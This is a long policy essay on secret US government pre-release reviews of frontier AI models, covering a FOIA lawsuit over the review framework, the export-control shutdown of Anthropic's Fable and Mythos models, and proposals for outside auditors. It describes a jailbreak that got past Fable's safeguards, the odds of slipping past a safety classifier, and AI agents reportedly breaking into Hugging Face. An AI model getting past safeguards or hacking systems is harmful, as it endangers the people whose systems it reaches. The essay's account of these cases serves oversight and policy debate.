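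Protect Democracy describes this access as exclusive, but the order does not use that word. Whether the access is exclusive matters to allied governments. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models.

The government's access under 3(b)(ii) comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These conditions answer the worry about trade secrets by protecting a company's model and information, but they do not require anyone to hide the conditions themselves. The conditions can be published without revealing the information they protect.

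Section 3(b)(iii) lets developers and the government choose trusted partners together. It states two aims, secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing the partners.

Section 3(c) contains the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing. This strengthens the case for confidentiality because outsiders have a weaker claim to see the terms of a voluntary arrangement. The argument is weaker if companies feel unable to refuse.

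Section 3 requires no public report on the models reviewed, the results or the decisions, and no report to Congress. No clause forbids such a report, except through the classified process and the protections for developers. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a citizen or developer who wants more disclosure must rely on another law.

### What is known of the August framework

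The framework officials produced under section 3(b) is seven pages long, dated July 31, 2026, and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Those details emerged in Protect Democracy's lawsuit. Almost everything else outsiders know about its contents comes from people who attended White House meetings in early August or heard about them.

Sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that a covered frontier model must be closed-source and meet loosely defined tests of capability and national-security risk. Those tests look broader than the order's cyber threshold for coverage, but the sources may have simplified them. According to Mitchell, officials told companies that open-weight models might be covered later.

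The framework reportedly restricts a company's own employees from using a model while the government has it. Nolan found that the companies at the August 4 briefing agreed to the arrangement, but some people in the industry felt officials had given little guidance on how it would work. Others said this was because the framework would change as the technology developed.

Officials have some reason to wait before publishing a document that is still changing, because readers might rely on terms that will soon be out of date. They could address this by publishing each version with its date. Companies have already had to decide whether to take part on the terms of the current version.

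### The request and the lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy, whose stated mission is to stop American democracy from declining into authoritarianism, sent nearly identical FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

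It asked for the framework's text, the names of companies that had joined or might join, and the legal authority for the program. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government and AI companies use to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The White House had announced GOLD EAGLE in July without naming the participating companies.

None of the agencies agreed to expedite Protect Democracy's requests. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to deliver its request another way. The other two did not acknowledge the requests they received within ten days, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

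Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and release all non-exempt records by September 30. The group argued that the records would soon lose much of their value. Congress was deciding whether to extend legal protections that GOLD EAGLE depended on, California legislators were about to vote on AI standards, and new models were going through the review.

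It cited as precedents cases in which courts had set deadlines for records about the census, an impeachment and the president's warrantless wiretapping program. Such orders make agencies answer sooner but do not settle whether an exemption applies.

Within about two weeks, the science office produced the first records, 132 pages with nearly everything of substance redacted. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed little beyond the involvement of the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead counsel for Protect Democracy, told Marcus that she expected to agree on a schedule for further records very soon.

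On September 15, the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request to the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for both programs, and the terms companies had received for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

ONCD answered for all four agencies on October 30. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. It sent a Vaughn index with its letter, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what the index contains.

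| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The earliest message about trusted partners is dated five weeks before the framework and one day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, so officials were evidently clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules. The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, so either the government gave companies no written terms or its search did not find them.

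### Exemption 1: national security

Exemption 1 protects records that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. ONCD claimed it for the framework and the messages about partners, writing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

In August, a White House official had spoken as though the framework were unclassified, telling Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". This fairly describes normal practice, since agencies hold a great deal of unclassified material that they never publish. But it is not an adequate answer to a FOIA request, because the agency needs an exemption to withhold the record and, if the case goes to court, has to justify its decision. Judges consider the matter afresh and read the exemptions narrowly,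 as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case.

The official's remark and the October letter could both be accurate. Officials may have classified the framework after August 3, or the official may have meant that most of it was unclassified. In the second case, Exemption 1 would cover only the classified passages. Seven pages is enough to define terms and describe procedures but far too short for a full set of hacking tests. The best candidates for secrecy are any threshold the document gives and the details of where the government keeps a model and who can access it, because those details would help a thief.

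Courts give agencies special deference on national security, but they still expect an explanation. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarizes a ruling from the same Washington court, which found the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's explanation for withholding paragraphs under Exemptions 1 and 3 "little more than boilerplate language". If judges examine individual paragraphs about intelligence methods, ONCD will probably have to explain why all seven pages of the framework must stay secret, which it may be able to do in a more detailed statement to the court.

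The case for confidentiality is stronger for the names of trusted partners, because someone trying to steal a powerful hacking model could use a list of organizations with early access to choose targets. Protect Democracy wants the names disclosed because, without them, the public cannot tell whether officials chose partners through favoritism or undue influence. Officials could partly address that concern by publishing the number of partners, their industries and the criteria for choosing them.

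Of the six things a review can disclose, the criteria and the test methods fit Exemption 1 best. The terms of the scheme fit it much less well, except where they describe security arrangements. Protect Democracy asked for neither the classified thresholds nor the tests.

### Exemptions 3 and 4: shared information and customer lists

Exemption 3 applies when another law protects a record from disclosure. ONCD cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Protect Democracy had given the same law's approaching expiry as a reason to release the records quickly.

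In its complaint, filed before it saw the exemptions, the group describes the act as protecting information that participants share. On that reading, the act would easily cover a company's warning about a software flaw, but it would cover a framework written by government officials only where the text repeats something a company supplied. The exemption ONCD claims might justify removing a few passages, but it seems a weak basis for withholding the scheme's terms as a whole.

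Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. ONCD claimed it only for the 28 messages, saying that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted by companies. Companies commonly keep customer lists from rivals, so the claim is plausible for names that are not already public.

Exemption 4 is a less convincing reason to withhold the government's own decisions. Suppose a company submitted 40 customers and officials cleared 20 of them. The list is the company's confidential information, but the standard officials used to choose among the customers is not, so Exemption 4 may protect the list without protecting the standard.

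Trade secrets are central to the general case for confidentiality, but ONCD did not claim Exemption 4, which covers them, to justify withholding the review framework itself.

### Exemption 5: advice and drafts

Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within the government. ONCD relied on the privileges for presidential communications, discussion before a decision, and lawyer-client advice. The aim is to let officials speak frankly, which they might not do if they expected their early drafts to become public.

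This fits the May 24 draft order well. According to the index, the draft includes discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. A court may well let the government withhold all of it. However, the government also identified this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If the government has no other record, outsiders have only the signed order, in which Trump cites his authority under the Constitution and laws in general terms.

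The finished framework is harder to keep confidential. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this are "textbook public records". The privilege for discussion before a decision normally covers the arguments that led to it, and the White House had already announced that the framework was complete. Later changes would not make the version companies received a draft.

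The privilege for presidential communications can cover records that passed between a president and close advisers, including final documents in their entirety, so Hammond's further claim that ONCD and the other agencies have no executive privilege is too simple. This privilege may be the government's best argument for withholding all seven pages, but officials weakened that argument by showing the framework to companies. A document that sets terms for people outside the government is hard to treat as confidential advice to the president.

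### Withholding passages or whole documents

FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked agencies that could not separate the material to state what proportion of a document was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through it. ONCD replied that it could release no part of the 60 pages.

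It is hard to believe that no part of the framework could be released. According to Axios, one passage says that nothing in the document restricts open models after their release. That passage is already public and contains no attack method, customer's name or legal advice. The government could probably also publish the definitions, the period of access and the procedure for submitting a model. It could release less of the draft order and the list of partners.

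As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on the exemptions. Officials could release more without one, because FOIA generally allows agencies to withhold exempt records but doesn't require it. Sean Cairncross, who led ONCD when it refused the request, lost his post in November. His successor is Kirsten Davies, previously the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

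Even if Protect Democracy won its lawsuit outright, the tests and their results would stay private. The group did not ask for any model's score, so the lawsuit cannot settle whether the government should publish what its reviews find.

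## The case for publishing the rules of the review

A government can publish the rules of a review and still keep its tests secret. Learner drivers can likewise find out which mistakes will fail them, but not which route they will drive. In two prominent appeals against the August framework's secrecy, critics ask for the standards, structure and procedure to be made public, but accept that some of the test material should stay classified.

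On September 9, 2026, 28 organizations made that request in a letter to President Trump. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the signatories came from both left and right. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which both favor free markets, signed alongside the progressive Center for American Progress and the consumer group Public Citizen. A fair-housing alliance and an association of voice actors also signed.

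These groups want different things from AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation has pushed for enforceable federal rules. R Street's Adam Thierer complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The Center for American Progress also calls the arrangement de facto licensing, but objects that Trump took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. Groups can want to read the rules whether they favor stricter reviews or none at all. The demand for publication therefore doesn't depend on one view of regulation, and it doesn't help in deciding how strict the rules should be.

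The signatories concede that there "may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but they insist on seeing its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They do not say how to handle an operational detail that there is also reason to withhold, such as a numerical threshold.

A month earlier, Londoño (2026) had specified more exactly what to withhold and what to publish in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute. He would withhold information that could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack, but publish the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art" and the criteria officials use. He argues that an evaluation gives the public a second opinion on a developer's claim that a model is safe, and that people have little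 reason to trust that opinion if they can't see who gave it or on what grounds.

The White House could answer that its reviews are meant to warn the government and give defenders of critical infrastructure a head start. A secret review can do that quite well. Londoño's argument holds only if the reviews are also meant to reassure the public, and officials have sometimes talked as if they were.

### Favoritism

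Suppose two companies submit equally capable models, and officials restrict one and clear the other. A critic can ask which criterion separates the two cases if the criteria are public, but if they are secret, officials can reply that the difference is classified. This argument assumes that officials have enough discretion to play favorites and that the published criteria would be precise enough to expose the favoritism.

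Some evidence supports the first assumption. In Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), the Commerce Secretary explained why the administration now trusted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, after months of conflict: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He may have meant that Anthropic had fixed a security problem, or that it had reconciled with the administration. One of Anthropic's founders was publicly praising the administration's data-center policy that week. In August a federal judge had struck down a Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. The blacklisting was separate from any model review, but it makes the suspicion reasonable.

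None of this proves that politics decided a review. But without published rules, even an honest official cannot point to a standard and show that he followed it. Londoño notes that secrecy invites suspicion whether officials approve a model or block it.

The best reply to the second assumption is that a phrase like "national-security risk" is broad enough to justify almost any outcome, so publishing it might only make favoritism look respectable. An inspector general with a security clearance could probably learn more from the case files than the public could from the rules, but the inspector would still need a rule to judge the files against. If the published rule turned out to be too vague, critics could press officials to tighten it.

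### Small and open-source developers

The coalition warns that a framework shared only with the largest companies may entrench their models and enable regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms come to steer the rules that govern them. This is a reason to publish only if the excluded firms have something to prepare for, and some do. A start-up whose closed model might reach the frontier next year would especially want to know about the reported limits on its own staff's access during the review. If its engineers use the unreleased model to write code, the start-up could lose a month's work just before launch because of those limits.

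Most small developers, however, may have nothing to prepare for. Mitchell's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and it excludes open models. Exclusion could help these developers, since they would face fewer obligations than their larger rivals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". It is still unclear whether this would outweigh the loss of customers who prefer government-reviewed products.

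This reply weakens the claim that the rules harm small developers, but a company still has to see the definition of a covered model to know that its models fall outside it. Mitchell reported that even the invited companies are relying largely on memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document at the August meeting. Publication would help OpenAI as well as start-ups, since a compliance team that misremembers a security requirement could break the terms by accident.

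### Congress

Legislators have trouble fixing gaps in rules they cannot read. According to Mitchell's sources, the final framework included no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. The omission matters because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier. Congress might well want to add such a process, but its members had to learn from a leak that it was missing.

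On August 4, 2026, Sen. Mark Warner's office announced that he and four other Democratic senators had asked the Trump administration to explain its standards for judging a model's national-security risk (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In their letter, the senators called for a statutory framework that would be "public, durable, and technically grounded" (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

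The claim that Congress cannot legislate on rules it has not seen is too strong if taken literally. Members have already introduced bills on frontier AI, and they can write rules that differ from the administration's. Officials could also show the framework to the relevant committees in private. The argument therefore holds only if the committees lack adequate private access.

Warner's signature suggests that this information was missing at first. As vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, he is one of the legislators most likely to receive a classified briefing, yet he was still asking basic questions in public. Officials may have briefed him since, but even then he could not discuss the text at an open hearing or ask small developers how a clause would affect them. Congress can legislate without the published framework, but probably less well.

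### Buyers and false assurance

A hospital that hears the government has reviewed a model may conclude that the model is safe to use with patients, even if the review covered only hacking and did not test whether the model leaks medical records or gives dangerous advice. Londoño asks whether a company that makes a false safety claim can still be held responsible for the damage if the government clears the model anyway. The company might at least cite the review in court as evidence that it had taken care.

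The danger is real only if buyers hear about reviews and read too much into them. Buyers have had some chance to hear about them. In June, Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic told customers in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published a report on those tests, so customers can't see the evidence behind the praise. According to Semafor, officials told companies at a meeting in August that they planned a public event to promote the framework and that its text would stay private.

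It is less clear how much buyers read into such statements. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* gives one reason for caution. It quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying the government tested Fable 5 before its release and approved the launch. If so, a customer who trusted that approval had the product for three days before the same government forced it offline.

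Publishing the rules could make the problem of false assurance worse. "Meets the federal standard" is a better advertising line than "took part in a confidential process", and few hospital managers would read seven pages of definitions. A plain warning, like the one in the joint reports of 2024, would probably help them more. Concern about false assurance is a good reason to publish what a review covers and leaves out, but a weak reason to publish everything else.

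### The restriction and release of Mythos and Fable

The government's handling of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what happens when officials judge a model without published criteria. The Commerce Department used export controls, which are binding law, as the August framework did not exist yet.

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos went to a small number of partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. On June 12, Lutnick sent the letter that led Anthropic to switch off both models worldwide.

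He used an "is informed" letter, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it needs an export license. The letter takes effect at once and requires no public comment. Just Security notes that the department has used the same power fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) states that his letter was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

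The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cites two sources of authority, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines in detail. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), for interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, on uses by foreign military intelligence. The regulation covers users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick applied the restriction to all foreign nationals and did not explain which military uses he had in mind. It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or code.

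The officials' explanations differed. The legal basis in the letter was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a further worry, that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. These problems would need different remedies, because a better filter might stop a jailbreak but would not address the risk from an untrustworthy partner.

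In July, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

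Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak, saying that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company still trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests.

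On June 26, Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. He wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor reported that more than 100 institutions, all American, were approved. The letter left the controls on Fable in place, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the "appropriate safeguards" were mainly limits on who could use Mythos, but the known parts of the letter don't show whether they were. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" and reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time. It was unclear, according to the same article, how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns.

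He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the conditions, under which Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. A rival could make the same promises but would not learn from them what score its own model needed.

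### Criteria an outsider could have applied

An outsider who wanted to check Lutnick's decisions could have started with the regulation. It allows the bureau to require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. But this legal standard doesn't specify anything a tester could measure.

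If the jailbreak let people do nothing with Fable that they could not already do with a weaker public model, that would count strongly against the restriction. Anthropic said this was the case, but it had a great deal of money at stake, and Sacks described a much graver flaw. An independent tester could have settled much of this dispute by running the Amazon researchers' prompts on a few other models.

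Anthropic, the company Lutnick had restricted, later proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria are the capability an attacker gains, how many different tasks the technique works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can discover it. Anthropic proposed them on the day Lutnick lifted the controls, too late to guide his decisions.

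It also lacks a rule for combining the scores. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3, and the Amazon technique scores 0 for capability gained, 1 for breadth, 3 for ease and 2 for discoverability. The high score for ease would be reasonable, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Adding the scores gives 6 out of 12, which sounds moderately serious. Multiplying them gives 0 out of 81, which reflects the view that an easy technique does no harm if it gives the attacker nothing new. Officials who had not chosen a method in advance could defend a decision based on either result.

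A successful repair needs an equally careful definition. If one attempt in 100 gets past the new classifier and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. A published standard would have to specify how many attempts to allow and how much detail is too much.

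Publishing the criteria beforehand would not have slowed the government down. That weakens its best defense, which is that officials could hardly wait for months of public comment if they believed a working cyberweapon was on sale to the public. Lutnick could also have named the criterion that Fable failed without describing the jailbreak. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it acts under a transparent process set by statute.

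Publishing the August framework would not supply this standard, since the Commerce Department can still send an "is informed" letter under separate law. But according to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that his bureau could still restrict the spread of a model whose developer skipped the voluntary review. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would therefore want to see the criteria for both the review and the restrictions.

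### What to publish and what to withhold

Neither the coalition nor Londoño goes through the six kinds of information a review can disclose. The table applies their general position to each kind, so some entries follow from their reasoning rather than from an explicit demand.

| Information | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the scheme | Which models qualify, how to submit one, how long access lasts and how officials choose trusted partners | Details of secure storage that would help a thief, and companies' trade secrets |
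| Criteria and thresholds | The skills officials measure, the definitions of key terms and the factors in a decision | Any cut-off that would reveal classified information |
| Test methods | The general procedure, including the state of the safeguards and the number of attempts | The tasks themselves and any undisclosed software flaws |
| Results | What the review covered and whether it found a serious problem | Findings detailed enough to help an attacker |
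| Decisions and reasons | The responsible office, the criterion that decided the case and any conditions | The technical evidence, where it describes a working attack |
| Evaluators' identity and interests | The agencies and outside bodies involved, their expertise and their conflicts of interest | The names of individual security staff |

The critics differ most on results. The coalition asks only for the framework, whereas Londoño also objects that the government doesn't publish what its evaluations find. He also criticizes the omission of evaluators' and trusted partners' names, so he might want more items in the table's middle column.

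The cut-off is the hardest item to decide whether to publish. If it stays secret, officials could move it after seeing a favored company's score without changing any of the published definitions. To guard against this, they could give the congressional intelligence committees a dated copy of the cut-off before testing begins. The committees could then check whether it had moved without showing it to anyone else.

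## The case for outside auditors, and who should choose them

An outside auditor can check evidence that a company or a government has good reason to keep private. The auditor agrees to keep the records confidential, reads them, questions the staff who produced them, and publishes a conclusion. A hospital will never see a developer's security logs, but it could learn from an auditor whether the developer's monitoring worked as claimed.

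Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, to firms that might buy them, and to penetration testers, who try to break into a client's systems at the client's request. They add that publication alone would not be enough for AI, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and most readers would need an expert to interpret them anyway.

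A full audit would cover more than tests of a single model. A company's own staff may use a model for months before release, and managers may overrule the safety team. Neither risk shows up in a model's score on 50 hacking tasks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company for deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want each finding to expire when the facts behind it change, because a model update can make a report misleading within days or weeks.

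People who favor outside audits disagree about who should hire the auditor. Some would leave the choice to the company, mainly for speed and expertise. Others want someone else to control the auditor's selection, payment or accreditation (formal recognition of competence). They worry that an auditor hoping for another contract will go easy on the company that awards it.

### Auditors hired by the company

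The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves the choice of auditor to the company. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Each commits to four layers of controls and audits, according to the text quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*.

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
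2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a model in training starts trying to reach the internet. The first layer should detect the attempt, and the second should detect any failure in the first. If both fail, the auditor may discover the fault and report it to the board committee, which can order a repair. The layers back each other up, but the company builds the first two, hires the auditor and appoints the committee.

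The phrase "operating as intended" also leaves the company a lot of freedom. If a company intends its monitoring to catch half of all hacking attempts, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring is operating as intended without saying whether half is enough. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might eventually provide a better test. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

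The Accord does not require anyone to publish an audit. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company need not share the report further. Yet the Accord's stated purpose includes giving customers and the public confidence in the technology. If they never see the findings, they can base their confidence only on the fact that an audit took place.

The Accord also has no procedure for choosing an auditor and no penalty for failing to hire one. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigor. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do this work, but her description of the gap is accurate.

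The Accord's auditors are to check the companies' controls, but they have no role in checking whether officials conducting voluntary government reviews applied the August framework's criteria consistently or tested a model properly.

On December 3, 2026, administration officials met representatives of the six companies and set the first dates, according to a White House statement summarized by Reuters.

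| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The dates make the Accord more concrete, but none of them is a deadline for completing an audit. A company could meet them all before its auditor had tested anything. The board meeting commitment is also weaker than the others, since the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting.

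Speed is still an advantage of this approach. A company can sign a contract with an auditor in a few weeks, whereas a new federal body would need legislation, money and staff. CAISI's small budget and quick succession of directors suggest how hard it can be for the government to build this capacity. Brundage and colleagues argue that with private auditors, including nonprofits, the public would not have to rely entirely on governments for expertise and agility.

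The accounting profession is already selling something similar. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA (the American accountants' professional body) and AIUC (a company that certifies AI agents). It combines SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

Outside specialists can also find problems that a company's own staff miss. Third-party evaluators think of new ways to probe a model and can measure some risks more precisely, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. These are strong arguments for using private experts but much weaker ones for letting the company choose them, because another body could assign the same specialists once it was ready to do so.

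### Taking the choice away from the company

The day before Trump signed the Accord, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, published *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). In it, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh note that drug companies cannot certify their own medicines, and they propose a federal clearinghouse that would stand between AI developers and auditors.

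1. The government creates the clearinghouse and gives it direct oversight of AI auditing firms.
2. The clearinghouse sets minimum standards and accredits the firms that meet them.
3. AI companies that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors.
4. When a company needs an audit, the clearinghouse assigns one of those auditors.
5. The auditor examines the company, knowing that the company did not choose it and cannot replace it with a friendlier firm next year.

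Suppose an auditing firm earns $3 million a year from one developer. If the developer chooses its own auditor, a harsh report could cost the firm that income from next year on. Under the clearinghouse, the firm's next assignment doesn't depend on whether the developer liked the last report. But the firm now has a reason to please the officials who run the clearinghouse, because its assignments depend on them.

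Garcia and Siegel Singh want private firms to do the audits partly because they expect federal agencies to become less neutral. They cite growing partisan influence and two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, which they say constrain agencies' independence and expertise. But a federal clearinghouse would face some of the same pressure, which could be a serious weakness. If White House officials could tell CAISI to stop publishing assessments, they might also try to influence which auditor examined a company they liked or disliked. Drawing auditors by lot from a list of qualified firms would make such influence harder.

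Because the fees are opt-in, a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, just as it can decline a voluntary government review. Someone would need to give developers a reason to take part. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits of the AI they buy, and that insurers could also provide an incentive. This might work well for a company that sells to banks and federal agencies, but less well for one that depends on advertising.

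Brundage and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. In accounting, companies still hire and pay their own auditors, but an auditor who approves bad accounts risks losing the right to practice.

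The paper proposes several protections against conflicts of interest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favorable report. People moving between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

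### How much assurance an audit gives

An independent audit can still be shallow. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence a report deserves. Auditors at the lower levels mostly draw conclusions about a particular system, while those at higher levels examine more of the company and rely less on what it tells them.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

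An auditor might ask whether a company's safety team can stop a launch. At a low assurance level, the auditor might read the company's policy and accept its claim that managers follow it. With more access, the auditor could read the records of past launches, interview the safety staff privately and look for a case in which managers ignored the team. The auditor might reach the same conclusion either way, but the one based on more access would deserve much more confidence. Publishing the assurance level would let customers see the difference.

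The people who proposed the levels have a stake in outside auditing. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Several of the paper's other contributors work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI. These ties are a reason to want someone else to decide when an audit has reached AAL-2. They don't make the levels wrong, and the proposal would impose disclosure and cooling-off rules on people like its authors.

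An audit can also examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

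This example is a problem for both camps. New York went further than either the Accord or the clearinghouse by making the audits compulsory, but that did not make up for their narrow scope. An accredited auditor assigned by lot could produce a flawless report on whether a chatbot gives out bomb recipes while thousands of teenagers grow dependent on it. Writing the audit criteria therefore carries at least as much influence as choosing the auditor.

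### Time, access and conflicts of interest

Evaluators' experience so far shows how much a company can shape an assessment without tampering with the result. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four business days, NPR reported.

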